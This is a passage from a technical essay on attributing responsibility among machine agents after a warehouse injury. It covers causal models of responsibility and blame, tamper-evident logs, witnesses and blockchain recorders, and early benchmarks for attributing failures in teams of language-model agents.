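The equation also needs evidence because it includes claims about things that never happened, including that the arm alone would have injured the worker and that a halt would have arrived in time. Investigators can test these claims by counterfactual replay, which means rerunning the recorded episode with one action changed, but only if they have the software versions, settings, sensor inputs and starting positions. If a planner produces different outputs from the same input, they will need many runs, and the result will be a probability. For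 instance, if a halt stops the machines in 70% of runs, the checker's silence has degree 1 with probability 0.7 and degree 0 with probability 0.3.

### Whose silence counts

Suppose a stock-counting program also had access to the emergency stop. If it had sent a halt, the worker would be unhurt, so its failure to send one also has degree 1. The same is true of a visitor who was standing beside a stop button and didn't press it. The equations don't distinguish the program or the visitor from the checker.

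In *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (2008), Halpern concedes that structural equations alone do not settle what counts as a cause, and adds a theory of defaults, meaning what normally happens. In later work with Christopher Hitchcock, he disregards imagined situations that are less normal than the actual one. Halpern's 2015 paper applies this to a bodyguard who puts an antidote in a victim's coffee when an assassin has already decided not to poison it. The victim dies only in a world where the assassin uses the poison and the bodyguard does nothing. That world is not at least as normal as the actual one, so the antidote does not count as a cause of the victim's survival.

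In the warehouse, halting was the normal response for the checker because of its duty, but it would have been unusual for the stock counter. The record therefore needs to include the duties in force at the time, which agent held each one, and the conditions that triggered it. An operator that writes its list of duties after the accident can choose which agent's failure to act looks abnormal.

### What the checker could have known

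The degree of responsibility depends on what happened, regardless of what anyone knew at the time. Chockler and Halpern define a separate degree of blame, which is the expected degree of responsibility over the situations an agent considered possible before it acted. To calculate it, they multiply the degree of responsibility in each situation by the probability the agent gave to that situation, then add the results.

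If the checker knew that both machines were about to move but gave a 0.1 probability that anyone was in the zone, its degree of blame is (0.1 × 1) + (0.9 × 0) = 0.1, though its degree of responsibility is still 1. Chockler and Halpern give the example of a firing squad of ten in which one rifle has a live bullet and nobody knows which. The person who fired the bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but all ten have a degree of blame of 1/10.

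An agent could escape blame by holding careless beliefs, so Chockler and Halpern also allow the calculation to use the beliefs it should have had. A doctor who does not know that a drug is dangerous for patients with high blood pressure has no blame relative to his actual beliefs. If the danger is well documented, a lawyer can argue that he should have known and checked the patient's blood pressure, which would make his blame high. If the worker's badge signal reached the checker in time, a competent checker might have put the probability of an occupied zone at 0.95, and the actual checker's blame would then be 0.95. If the signal arrived after the machines moved, a blame of 0.1 may be fair.

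Investigators need each agent's inputs, the times those inputs arrived, and any probability the agent calculated. A checker built on a language model may not have calculated one. Investigators would then have to estimate what probability its inputs supported, and the blame figure would be no more precise than that estimate.

The definition also has the awkward consequence that a machine can be less to blame for an injury if it expected another machine to cause the injury anyway. Suppose the cart assigned a probability of 0.1 to the zone being occupied and expected no halt. If it expected the arm to stay out, its blame is 0.1 × 1 = 0.1. If it was certain that the arm would enter too, its blame is 0.1 × 1/2 = 0.05.

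### Blaming a group and dividing the blame

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's related measure, "blameworthiness", depends on how much an agent believed its action raised the probability of harm, and is lower if acting differently would have been burdensome. If the cart and the arm were each sure the other would injure the worker anyway, both get a score of 0.

Friedenberg and Halpern (2019), in *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, show the problem with 100 fishermen on a lake where the fish will die out if at least 10 of them overfish. Each expects at least 10 others to overfish, so each overfishes too and has a blameworthiness near 0. Yet together they destroyed the fish population. Friedenberg and Halpern therefore begin with what the group could have done. For each alternative the group could have brought about, they calculate

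δ × (N − c)/N,

where δ is the reduction in the probability of harm, c is the extra cost of coordinating and acting on the alternative, and N sets how much costs count. The group's blameworthiness is the highest value among the alternatives. If the fishermen share no language and have no way to coordinate, it is close to 0. If they could easily have agreed on fines for overfishing, it may be high.

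The Shapley value, from game theory, can be used to divide a group's blame among its members. If the agents join the group one at a time, each is credited with the increase in the group's blameworthiness when it joins. An agent's share is its average credit over every possible order of joining. This is the only method that meets three requirements: the shares add up to the whole group's blame, renaming the agents does not change their shares, and an agent that contributes more to every group does not get a smaller share.

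For the warehouse, assume that everyone knew an injury would follow and that preventing it had no downside. The checker could have prevented it alone, but the cart and the arm could have done so only together. The three can join in six orders, and in each order the credit goes to the machine whose joining makes prevention possible. That is the checker in the four orders where it is not last, and whichever machine joins second in the other two. The checker's share is therefore 4/6, and the cart and the arm get 1/6 each. An insurer could at least use these shares as a starting point. But if the cart and the arm had no way to coordinate, they could not have prevented the injury even together, and the checker's share rises to 1. The record would therefore need to show which communication channels were available, including unused ones.

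The shares also depend on beliefs and costs that are hard to establish. In one of Friedenberg and Halpern's examples, a committee of seven fails to pass a bill, and a member who voted no believes that colleagues could have changed votes through social pressure. The group's blameworthiness is 0.390 and hers is 0.073. If changing her own vote would have cost her 500 units instead of 2,000, hers rises to 0.120 and the group's stays the same. If instead she thinks social pressure is less effective, the group's falls from 0.390 to 0.317, but hers rises from 0.073 to 0.079 because her own vote matters more. Friedenberg and Halpern leave open whose beliefs and costs to use, and in a dispute each maker would propose the ones that favoured it.

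Some philosophers reject the idea that shares of responsibility must add up to the whole. Friedenberg and Halpern cite David Cooper's comparison with a stew, whose flavour comes from how the ingredients combine and cannot be divided among them. By contrast, they report that Ferey and Dehez applied the Shapley value to legal cases in which one person's act affected the damage done by the next, and found that the results seemed to fit some earlier court decisions.

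### Decisions made in sequence

Friedenberg and Halpern give each agent a single action, but warehouse agents make many decisions, and early ones limit what is possible later. In *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2021) model such sequences of decisions as a multi-agent Markov decision process. At each step, the agents' actions together affect the system's next state and the reward it receives. Each agent follows a policy, a rule for choosing actions, and the system's performance is its expected total reward, with later rewards counting for less.

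They then score each agent by its contribution to the system's inefficiency. If the best set of policies would earn 100 on average and the actual set earns 70, the shortfall is 30. The planner's policy of sending machines through busy zones might account for part of it, and the checker's slow reviews for another part.

The score measures how a policy affects expected performance, which is a different question from who caused the injury. A reckless policy lowers expected performance even if nobody is hurt, and accidents can still happen under a good policy. The score would suit an operator deciding what to change before restarting the line, but the worker's lawyer needs an account of the events that led to this injury. Calculating the score also requires someone to value injuries and deliveries on the same reward scale.

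Investigators usually have to estimate an agent's policy from its recorded behaviour, and a poor estimate could make a careful agent look careless. Triantafyllou and colleagues therefore adapt their methods to be "Blackstone-consistent", after the jurist who preferred letting ten guilty people escape to punishing one innocent person. They aim to avoid blaming an agent more than it deserves when its policy is uncertain. This caution may leave some of the shortfall unexplained.

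### Choosing a model and computing the answer

All these results depend on which variables the model includes. So far, the planner has had no degree, because its decision to send both machines was part of the background. If the model includes that decision as one variable, the decision has degree 1, because cancelling it keeps both machines out. If the model includes separate orders to the cart and the arm, each order has degree 1/2, even though the planner did the same thing. The formula gives degrees to events, so somebody has to decide how to combine the degrees of an agent's events.

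Halpern considers it a strength that an event can be a cause in one reasonable model and not in another, because this focuses the argument on whether the model fits the world. Forest fire investigators normally treat oxygen as a background condition, but oxygen might be the most interesting cause of a fire on Mount Everest. A company that writes the model can likewise treat its own decisions as background conditions. It would be safer for the parties to agree on the variables before they see the results, or at least to publish the degrees of responsibility under each side's model.

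Under some definitions, whether one agent is a cause also depends on what another agent could have done. In another of Halpern's examples, company A dumps 100 kilograms of pollutant in a river, company B dumps 60, and the fish die. If it takes 120 kilograms to kill them, each company is a cause. If 50 kilograms is enough, the two companies are jointly the cause under the 2015 definition, like the cart and the arm. If it takes 80, only A is a cause under that definition, since its 100 kilograms would have killed the fish whatever B did. Under the earlier versions, B is also a cause if A could have dumped, for example, 50 kilograms, but not if A could only have dumped 0 or 100. Halpern notes that the law would typically count B as a contributor, and he doubts that B's status should depend on what A might have dumped.

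Even with an agreed model, the calculation can become impractical. Halpern proves that checking whether a single event is a cause under the 2015 definition is NP-complete. In the worst case, the work required by every known method grows extremely fast as the problem gets larger. Checking causes under the earlier definitions is harder still, and so is calculating a degree of responsibility. The warehouse model has three yes-or-no events, so there are eight combinations to check. Twenty events have about a million combinations, and forty have about a trillion. Real models may have structure that allows shortcuts, but investigators will often have to select a small set of events first. If they leave out the manager who marked the delivery urgent, the calculation cannot assign that manager any responsibility.

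### Causal responsibility and legal fault

Legal scholars have their own repair of the but-for test, Richard Wright's NESS test, which counts an event as a cause if it is a necessary element of a sufficient set of conditions. The cart's entry and the missing halt were together enough to injure the worker, and the missing halt alone would not have been, so the entry counts as a cause. Halpern's 2008 paper gives conditions under which a version of this test is equivalent to the Halpern–Pearl definition, and all of Halpern and Pearl's original examples meet them. Courts and engineers could therefore often agree on the causes.

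They may still disagree about the consequences. Chockler and Halpern point out that, in standard American injury law, a defendant's responsibility does not shrink because someone else also caused the harm. If Suzy's and Billy's rocks hit a $100 bottle at the same moment, each has a degree of responsibility of 1/2. Under joint and several liability, however, the owner can recover the full $100 from Suzy if Billy has no money. The same rule could help the worker if one of the makers went bankrupt.

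An event with degree 0 may also matter legally. Chockler and Halpern expect that a court would probably hold Billy partly responsible even if his rock arrived too late. In the interlock case, the order to the cart did not contribute to the injury, but it may have broken a safety rule, and the regulator has good reason to stop the planner from sending similar orders. A verdict should therefore report breaches of duty separately from degrees of responsibility.

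Moral judgment also depends on intentions and the merits of the alternatives, which Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave out of their formulas. They give the example of a child who pulls a gun's trigger out of curiosity and kills his father. The child has degree of responsibility 1 but may have no blame, because he did not know what would happen. Someone who left the gun within reach may deserve most of the moral criticism.

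### The responsibility gap

In the warehouse example, the highest degree of responsibility goes to a program's failure to send a message, but a program cannot pay damages or regret anything. In 2004, Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn while in use create a "responsibility gap". People can fairly be held responsible for a machine's behaviour only if they know enough about it and have enough control over it. A machine that keeps learning develops behaviour that nobody wrote and that its maker cannot fully predict. Matthias concluded that the maker and the operator may both fail to meet these conditions, and that the machine is not a suitable target for blame either.

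But the cart's maker may know the risk of failure without being able to predict which worker its classifier will miss. Suppose tests show that the classifier misses one kneeling person in 100. If every miss leads to an injury and the misses are independent, the probability of at least one injury in 100 encounters with kneeling people is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.63. Chockler and Halpern's degree of blame requires only such probabilities, so a manager who knew the figure and approved the sale could have a degree of blame of 0.63 for someone being injured.

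The philosopher Sven Nyholm replied in 2018 that people set the goals of self-driving cars and military robots, supervise them, and can stop or update them. He therefore treats the machines' actions as part of a collaboration in which humans are in charge. This argument works better for a cart with an attentive supervisor than for a planner that issues thousands of orders an hour. Friedenberg and Halpern's measure of group blameworthiness helps with some of the cases that Nyholm's argument fits less well, because a company's staff may be highly blameworthy as a group even if no employee could have prevented the injury alone.

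Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci argued in 2021 that there are at least four responsibility gaps: culpability, moral accountability, public accountability, and people's active responsibility to prevent harm. The distinction matters because strict liability could cover the worker's treatment even if no one was culpable, and the operator could still owe the regulator an explanation of why it trusted the checker.

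All these replies need evidence of what people knew and could have done. If the cart's classifier retrains every night and the operator keeps only the latest version, investigators cannot measure how often the version in use on the day of the injury missed kneeling workers. The maker could then truthfully claim that nobody knows how foreseeable the injury was, but only because the operator had deleted the version investigators needed to test.

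## Keeping records trustworthy with and without a blockchain

After an accident, the company that holds a machine's log may also be the one that would have to pay. If the cart's maker could delete the entry in which its classifier reported an empty zone, or the operator could add an approval that nobody gave, investigators might blame the wrong party. No technique can stop a company from altering files on its own computers, but engineers can make a record tamper-evident, so that other people can detect the change. Some use signed logs that outsiders check and others use a blockchain, but both methods rely on the same few cryptographic tools.

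### Signatures, hash chains and Merkle trees

A hash function turns data of any length into a short string of fixed length. The widely used SHA-256 function produces 32 bytes. Changing one character of the input produces an unrelated hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same hash.

A digital signature uses hashes to tie an entry to whoever made it:

1. The cart generates two linked keys. It keeps the private key secret, and its maker publishes the public key together with the cart's identity.
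2. When the cart logs an entry, it calculates the entry's hash and combines the hash with the private key to produce a signature.
3. Anyone who has the entry, the signature and the public key can check whether they match. If somebody has changed the entry, they don't.

A signature on a log entry shows only that someone with the private key signed it. An operator that keeps copies of all its machines' keys can sign new entries for any of them. Signing each entry separately also doesn't reveal whether any are missing.

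A hash chain makes deletions detectable. Each entry eₖ gets a hash that also covers the hash before it:

hₖ = H(hₖ₋₁ ‖ eₖ),

where H is the hash function and ‖ means joining two pieces of data. If someone removes entry 42, the stored hash of entry 43 no longer matches, and neither does any later one. But whoever holds the log can simply recalculate all the later hashes, or cut off the end of the log and leave a shorter chain that is perfectly valid. The chain therefore protects the log only if someone else has a copy of a recent hash. Once the cart has signed its latest hash and sent it to an outsider, its maker can't change the earlier entries without contradicting the cart's own signature.

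Checking an old entry against a recent hash means working through every entry in between. A Merkle tree, named after the cryptographer Ralph Merkle, avoids this by hashing entries in pairs, then hashing the results in pairs, until a single hash remains at the top, called the root. With four entries a, b, c and d, the calculation is:

- h_ab = H(h_a ‖ h_b) and h_cd = H(h_c ‖ h_d)
- root = H(h_ab ‖ h_cd)

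To prove that c is in the log, its owner supplies c, h_d and h_ab. The auditor hashes c, combines the result with h_d to get h_cd, combines that with h_ab, and checks that the final result matches the signed root. Doubling the number of entries adds only one hash to the proof, so a proof for a log of 2²⁰ (1,048,576) entries needs 20 hashes, or 20 × 32 = 640 bytes. The regulator could verify one order to the cart this way without seeing the operator's other million entries.

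Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, estimated that proving a randomly chosen event was in a log of 80 million events might take 800 megabytes with a hash chain, but 3 kilobytes with their tree. On one processor core, their prototype added 1,750 events per second, or 10,500 if other hardware did the signing. Signing therefore took about 0.48 of the 0.57 milliseconds that each event required. Their presentation slides also report more than 8,000 audits per second.

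### Showing different histories to different people

Suppose the operator keeps one log for the whole warehouse. It gives the insurer a version without the worker's badge signal, so the injury looks unforeseeable, and gives the planner's maker a version with the signal, so the planner looks at fault. Each version has an unbroken chain and a properly signed root, so neither recipient can find anything wrong with its copy. Computer scientists call this equivocation.

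The recipients can compare roots to expose an operator that kept two histories. If the operator signed two different roots for the first 5,000 entries, the two signatures together prove it. The insurer and the maker can show this to a court without knowing which history is true or trusting each other.

The two roots usually cover logs of different lengths, because the log grows between checks. Crosby and Wallach's main contribution was a short proof that the longer log begins with the same entries as the shorter one. To prove this for a log that has grown from three entries to seven, the owner sends five hashes: one covering entries 1 and 2, one each for entries 3 and 4, one covering entries 5 and 6, and one for entry 7. The auditor calculates the old root from the first two hashes and the new root from all five. If both match the signed roots, the owner has only added entries since the first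 check.

These proofs work only if someone asks for them. Crosby and Wallach assume that the log's owner is completely untrustworthy but that at least one auditor is honest. They also require whoever adds an entry to pass the new signed root to auditors immediately. Otherwise, the cart's maker and the operator could agree a week later to replace the entry.

Certificate Transparency applies this design to the web. Browsers use certificates to check that they have reached a bank's real site, but a company that issues certificates may issue a false one by mistake or after an attack. Certificate Transparency puts certificates in public logs so that the bank can look for any it did not request. Nordberg (2014), in *Auditable logs?*, notes that it uses Merkle trees of the kind Crosby and Wallach describe. Even in a log of a billion certificates, a proof that one is present needs only 30 hashes,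 or 960 bytes. Separate organisations run the logs and do not have to agree on a common order for the certificates. A false certificate in a log has a valid proof too, so someone at the bank must still recognise it as false.

### Witnesses that check behaviour

An outsider who holds a log's root hashes can detect changes to the log but can't tell whether the agent behaved correctly. *PeerReview* (Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel, 2007) gives each machine in a network a set of witnesses, other machines that check whether its log has been changed and whether it behaved correctly.

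Under their scheme, the warehouse planner would log each plan before sending it to the checker, and attach a signed hash that covers the new log entry. The checker would verify the hash, log the plan's arrival and send back a signed hash of its own. Each would then have evidence that the other logged the message. In the case of the silent checker, a signed acknowledgement would have shown investigators that the plan arrived and that the failure came later.

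The planner and the checker then forward the hashes they receive to each other's witnesses. The checker's witnesses ask it for the stretch of log between the oldest and newest of these hashes. If the checker has kept two versions of its log, no single chain will contain all the hashes. The witnesses also start a copy of the checker's software from a saved state, feed it the logged inputs and compare its outputs with the logged ones. Any difference is evidence against the checker that others can verify. Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel point out in *The Case for Byzantine Fault Detection* that such a record can settle cases in which two machines accuse each other of failing.

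A checker that ignores the witnesses is harder to handle, because they can't tell a refusal from a slow network. PeerReview marks the checker as "suspected" until it answers, and the other machines can stop dealing with it in the meantime.

The replay works only if the software always produces the same output from the same inputs. Haeberlen and colleagues had to change 467 lines of the operating system to remove random behaviour when they added PeerReview to a file server. A planner built on a language model can give different answers to the same question, so its witnesses would see differences even if it had done nothing wrong. Engineers could log the model's answers as inputs and replay only the software around it. The witnesses could then check whether the planner sent the order that the model produced, but not whether that order was justified.

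Haeberlen and colleagues measured the costs on the hardware of the time:

- **Delay.** A minimal request to a file server took 78 microseconds on average without PeerReview and 1,624 with it. With dummy signatures it took 144, so real signatures accounted for nearly all of the increase. The total increase of about 1.5 milliseconds is less than the 8.3 milliseconds that Nian and colleagues' Aegis added to each tool call.
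- **Capacity.** With two witnesses per server, each server could handle only about a third of its normal load, since it also had to replay the work of two others. When requests came in short bursts and the servers put off their audits until quiet periods, they got back nearly all of their capacity.
- **Traffic and storage.** In an email system with five witnesses per machine, each machine's network traffic rose from 18.0 to 80.5 kilobits per second. Its log grew by 14.4 megabytes an hour, or roughly 125 gigabytes a year.

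Traffic also limits how far the scheme can grow. If up to 10% of machines may be faulty and every fault must be detected, each machine needs more witnesses than there are faulty machines. Haeberlen and colleagues estimated that the email system could then grow to about 130 machines on home broadband. Accepting a very small risk of missing a fault reduces the number of witnesses needed. If each of 1,000 machines has nine randomly chosen witnesses, the chance that all nine witnesses for a given machine are faulty is 0.1⁹, or one in a billion, so the chance of this happening to any of the 1,000 machines is about one in a million. With a similar allowance for missed faults, the estimate for the email system rises to more than 10,000 machines.

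A warehouse has far fewer machines, and if one company controlled most of them, choosing witnesses at random would be a mistake. The cart's maker, the arm's maker and the insurer would be better witnesses for the operator's log because each could lose money if the operator altered it.

PeerReview detects a fault only after it has affected a correctly working machine. Haeberlen and colleagues say that accountability alone is not enough when a fault has serious, irreversible effects, such as a cash machine paying out money. Injuries are also irreversible, so the warehouse would still need interlocks and emergency stops.

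### The proposal to back explanations with a blockchain

A blockchain is also a hash chain. Its participants group signed entries into blocks, and each block contains the hash of the one before. Many computers keep copies and follow a consensus procedure to decide which block comes next. In a permissionless blockchain such as Bitcoin, anyone can take part. Bitcoin's procedure, proof of work, makes computers compete to solve a puzzle, so an attacker would have to use a lot of computing power to change earlier blocks. In a permissioned blockchain, only known participants can add blocks. Many blockchains also run smart contracts, which are programs whose results the participants accept automatically.

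Calvaresi and colleagues, in their 2019 proposal, wanted to use a blockchain for something other than investigating accidents. Suppose a drone finds a forest fire that is too large for it to handle alone. It has to persuade a person at the firefighting centre to send more drones, but a full account of its plans and of what will happen if nobody acts would take too long. The blockchain is meant to make up for the short or unfaithful explanations that Calvaresi and colleagues allow in such cases, by confirming the drone's identity and reputation. They illustrate the trade-off with four situations:

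| Situation | Time available (seconds) | Quality of explanation | Recipient's understanding | Blockchain support | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enough time, capable recipient | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 10/10 |
| Little time, capable recipient | 5 | 7 | 10 | 3 | 10/10 |
| Enough time, full explanation, less capable recipient | 10 | 10 | 5 | 0 | 10/5 |
| Enough time, simplified explanation, less capable recipient | 10 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 5/5 |

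Apart from the times, the numbers are scores that Calvaresi and colleagues made up to illustrate their idea. In each row, the gain is the explanation's quality plus the blockchain's support, set against what the recipient can understand. Adding quality and support makes sense only if three points of reputation can replace three points of explanation. That may be reasonable for a dispatcher who mainly wants to know whether the alarm is genuine, but the dispatcher can't work out from a good reputation how many drones to send or which way the fire is moving. The last row is harder to defend, because the drone had time for a better explanation and the recipient could have understood one, yet the recipient gets an explanation of quality 2 to save effort.

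They also consider a drone with a poor reputation, which they compare to the boy who cried wolf. If it has time, it can send pictures of the fire and win back some trust, but otherwise their decision procedure rejects its request. A drone that has raised several false alarms could therefore find a real fire and get no help.

If the firefighting centre runs the drones, it doesn't need a blockchain for any of this, because it can keep their reputations in its own database. The proposal makes more sense for drones from several companies that don't trust one another's databases. However, the blockchain would preserve an unfaithful explanation exactly as the drone gave it, and an investigator might mistake its permanence for accuracy. It would be safer for the drone to also store its full inputs and intermediate results, and to publish their hash together with the short explanation. The dispatcher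 could act on the short explanation, and an inquiry could later compare it with the stored data.

### Reservations from the same researchers

The group had already tested a prototype combining a blockchain with software agents in *Trusted Registration, Negotiation, and Service Evaluation in Multi-Agent Systems* (Calvaresi, Dubovitskaya and colleagues, 2018). The tests covered four scenarios, some of which included malicious agents or agents that had stopped working. *The Good, the Bad, and the Ethical Implications* (Calvaresi, Calbimonte and colleagues, 2019) describes a later version that runs on Hyperledger Fabric, a permissioned blockchain. Each agent starts with a reputation of 6 out of 10. After one agent performs a service for another, both rate the result, and a smart contract updates the ledger. If the ratings differ too much, the system invites the agents to revise them and then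 consults another agent with a higher reputation, so agents with good reputations help decide the reputations of others.

The paper acknowledges that Fabric limited how many agents the system could support. It also criticises the common claim that blockchains save money by removing the need for a trusted third party. Fabric needs someone to register members and issue their keys, and spreading that job over several organisations may cost more than paying one to do it. In the warehouse, whoever registers the machines could admit an extra "cart" under its own control, no matter how many copies of the ledger exist. The paper concludes that a blockchain is not always necessary and can overcomplicate a system.

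The paper's ethical objections concern fairness. In a fair reputation system, people must be able to establish who gave a rating, trace the transaction behind it and have reason to believe it is accurate. A blockchain helps with the first two but not with accuracy. The paper cites research on online reviews in which people held back criticism when they were not anonymous, partly because they feared retaliation. A few unlucky early ratings may also stay on an agent's record permanently.

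Calvaresi, Piguet and colleagues list eight challenges in *Ethical Concerns and Opportunities in Binding Intelligent Systems and Blockchain Technology*, several of which affect accountability. If two people's software agents agree a contract and it goes wrong, there may be no platform to hold liable, and it is unclear whether the people should answer for a decision they delegated. Complex smart contracts give their developers an advantage over users who cannot foresee what the code will do. Companies can normally undo a faulty software update, but they cannot easily replace a smart contract, because all the participating organisations have to agree on the new version. A warehouse that put its zone rules in a smart contract could have to keep running a dangerous rule while the makers negotiated a correction.

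### Blockchain recorders for robots

In *Black Block Recorder*, White, Caiazza and colleagues (2019) use a blockchain in a way much closer to what an accident inquiry needs. They worry that someone with physical access to a robot could alter its log, or that the robot's maker could shorten it after an accident. Sending the complete log elsewhere would use too much of a mobile robot's bandwidth and energy, and could break rules on data retention. Memory chips that nobody can overwrite would cost too much.

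Their recorder runs in a protected part of the robot's computer and captures messages directly from sources such as the laser scanner and the planner. The log itself can go into any storage. For each message, the recorder calculates

hᵢ = HMAC(hᵢ₋₁, messageᵢ),

where HMAC is a hash function that also takes a key, and the key is the previous result. The chain starts from a random number, so that two logs with similar beginnings do not produce the same series of hashes. From time to time, the recorder sends a checkpoint, consisting of the message's number i and the hash hᵢ, to a permissioned blockchain. A smart contract there controls who may add checkpoints. After an accident, an auditor recalculates the chain from the stored log and compares it with the last published checkpoint.

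White and colleagues prefer a hash chain to Crosby and Wallach's tree because adding a message takes the same small amount of computation however long the log is. Checking the chain takes more computation, but the auditor's computers can handle that better than the robot's. After a brief power cut, the recorder can continue from its last hash, whereas some earlier designs needed a secret key that the power cut would have erased. White and colleagues avoid Bitcoin because of its fees and its developers' objections to people filling it with unrelated data. They also note that a blockchain preserves the order of its entries but not the exact time of each event, so accurate times still depend on the robot's clock.

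The blockchain in this design holds only hashes, so a few independent servers that sign and compare checkpoints could do much the same job. White and colleagues object that a central authority would need a further chain of trust, and that copies in an ordinary distributed database can be hard to reconcile after some devices have been compromised. The first objection is fair if one company runs the only server, but weaker if the regulator, the insurer and two rival makers each run one.

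Other teams have put more of the robots' activity on the ledger. *Robotchain* (Fernandes and Alexandre, 2019) records factory robots' actions on a ledger built with the Tezos blockchain, both to find production bottlenecks and to document unintended or malicious behaviour. *Blockchain Design for an Embedded System* (Falcone, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) presents a shared map for groups of small robots that climb lattice structures in space. Its consensus procedure, Proof of Validity, ties the effort of adding a block to the robots' intended work instead of to solving a puzzle, as Bitcoin does. More recently, the developer laurafbec published *Immutable & Explainable Black Box Recorder*, software that keeps a robot's record on a blockchain and uses a language model to turn the record into explanations. The blockchain can protect the record the model reads, but it can't ensure that the model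 summarises it correctly.

Falcone and colleagues' robots communicate by LoRa, a long-range, low-power but very slow radio system. At 5 kilobits per second, a plausible rate for LoRa, a 32-byte root takes about 0.05 seconds to send and a 640-byte Merkle proof about one second, ignoring the overhead of each radio packet. A megabyte of ledger entries would take almost 27 minutes. Robots with such radios can exchange signed roots easily but would have trouble keeping full copies of a busy ledger.

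### What consensus adds

Witnesses can prove that someone kept two histories, but only afterwards. Consensus can stop the second history from taking effect.

Suppose a program allocates zones in the warehouse, and each machine may enter a zone only after reserving it, but the program reserves the same zone for both the cart and the arm. With signed logs, the two reservations prove that the program broke its own rule, but both machines may have moved by the time anyone compares them. With a blockchain, the participants would accept the first reservation and reject the second, so the second machine would stay out if it waited for their decision.

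Most warehouses don't need consensus for this, because the operator can run one reservation system and connect it to an interlock. If the system fails, everyone knows who ran it. Consensus is useful when no participant will let another make the decision. Rival drone companies that share air corridors may be in this position if no public authority allocates the corridors. Each company could sign its own log, but none would want a competitor to decide which request came first.

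Smart contracts can then enforce the outcome. Calvaresi and colleagues describe a delivery drone that approaches a house with a computer-controlled window. The window looks up the order on the blockchain, checks that the drone belongs to the swarm that signed the contract, and opens. A window with the swarm's public key could check a signed delivery order without a blockchain. The ledger would help more if several companies could cancel or reassign the order and the window needed the latest version. Even then, the contract relies on a sensor or a person to report whether the parcel arrived.

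### Delay, broken links and erasure

Consensus takes time. Bitcoin adds a block about every ten minutes, during which a cart moving at 2 metres per second could travel 1.2 kilometres. Permissioned blockchains are much faster, but their participants still have to exchange several rounds of messages. Capacity can also be a problem. Calvaresi and colleagues cite a limit of 60 transactions per second for a proof-of-work blockchain that keeps certain security guarantees, while Crosby and Wallach logged 1,750 events per second on one processor core. A system that publishes only roots avoids this limit, since one root can cover millions of entries. Proof of work also uses a lot of energy, which is a good reason not to run it on battery-powered robots, but permissioned blockchains don't need proof of work.

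Intermittent radio links are a more basic problem. Many permissioned blockchains can tolerate faults in just under a third of their participants. With ten robots, up to three may be faulty, and seven must agree on each block. If a hill or a collapsed building splits the swarm into two groups of five, neither group can add anything until the link returns. In a blockchain like Bitcoin, both groups could continue, but they would later have to abandon the shorter history and add its entries again. Accidents may well happen while communications are failing, so a recorder should never have to wait for consensus before it saves an entry. With signed logs, each robot keeps recording and exchanges roots with whichever robots it can reach, and the groups compare roots when they reconnect.

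The right to erasure is a problem for both methods, but a bigger one for a blockchain. Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right to have their personal data deleted in some circumstances. Calvaresi and colleagues point out that permanence is a basic feature of a blockchain, and that it may be unclear who must delete data when nobody is in charge. They cite the Open Data Institute's view that public blockchains are probably unsuitable for personal data.

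An operator can keep the data elsewhere and publish only hashes, but a plain hash may still reveal the data. If the warehouse has 10,000 badge numbers, anyone can hash all of them and see which one matches. White and colleagues' random starting number would not fully prevent this. If their recorder published two consecutive checkpoints, anyone could use the first as the key and test guesses for the message behind the second. Adding a separate random number to each entry before hashing prevents this. Once the operator deletes the entry and its random number, the remaining hash can't be used to test guesses. This may or may not legally count as erasure. Crosby and Wallach describe a related method for a log kept by one organisation, which lets the owner delete entries under an agreed rule, such as a maximum age, and prove that it deleted no others.

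### Entries that are false or missing

Blockchains and signatures can prove that someone made an entry and that nobody has changed it since an outsider received its hash, but they cannot prove that the entry is true. Haeberlen and colleagues give the example of a faulty weather station that reports a light breeze as a heavy gale. Storing more copies of the report would not expose the error, but comparing it with a second station's reading or a satellite image could.

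Proofs of completeness are limited too. When two agents exchange a message, each can show that the other should have logged it, but they can collude to leave out a message that affects nobody else. No other party can report an event inside a single machine, such as the classifier's confidence that a zone was empty. If the cart's software leaves that value out before hashing the entry, the chain will still be intact. White and colleagues reduce this risk by capturing data directly from its source, but someone still has to decide in advance which data to capture.

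The newest entries in every log are also unprotected, because an attacker who takes control of the cart can rewrite whatever it has recorded since it last sent out a hash. If the cart sends a hash every ten minutes, the whole accident may fall within the unprotected period. Hashes also can't restore a lost log. If the operator destroys the log, the published roots prove that it existed, which may count against the operator in court, but investigators can't recover what the checker received from them.

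### When each method is warranted

For a site like the warehouse, signed logs with outside witnesses are enough, because the companies know one another, the operator has authority over the site, and a regulator or court can settle disputes. The most important requirements are that each machine holds its own private key, that neither the operator nor the maker keeps a copy, and that signed hashes reach people with different interests soon after each event. The hashes take up little data. PeerReview's were 156 bytes each, so a machine that sent one every second would use 13.5 megabytes a day. At most about a second of its record could then be changed undetected, and the cart travels 2 metres in that time.

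A permissioned blockchain is worth the extra resources if several organisations must act on one shared history, they cannot accept any member or higher authority as its keeper, and a conflicting entry would do harm before witnesses could expose it. The organisations also need reliable network connections and enough time to wait for agreement. If they only want evidence for later inquiries, they can appoint one another as witnesses instead, and the organisations that would have run the blockchain are often enough.

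A public blockchain is useful in a narrower case, when an operator cannot tell in advance who will need to trust its record. The operator can publish one root a day in one transaction, and people it has never dealt with can later check any entry from that day. Entries made since the last root are unprotected, so the machines would still have to send signed hashes to witnesses between roots.

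## Experiments on finding the responsible agent from the record

Even with a complete and signed record, investigators still have to work out from it which agent caused the failure and at which step, and a run by a team of agents can contain hundreds of messages. Since 2025, researchers have been testing whether programs can do this task, which they call failure attribution. Most of the tests use teams of language-model agents that search the web, answer questions or repair software, because these teams fail often and their failures don't hurt anyone.

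### One agent and one step for each failure

Shaokun Zhang and colleagues published the first benchmark for the task, Who&When, in 2025, with 184 logs of failed runs. According to *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), 126 logs come from teams that a program called CaptainAgent assembled automatically, and 58 come from Magentic-One, a team that engineers designed by hand. For each log, human experts agreed on one responsible agent and one decisive step, the earliest step whose correction would have turned the failure into a success.

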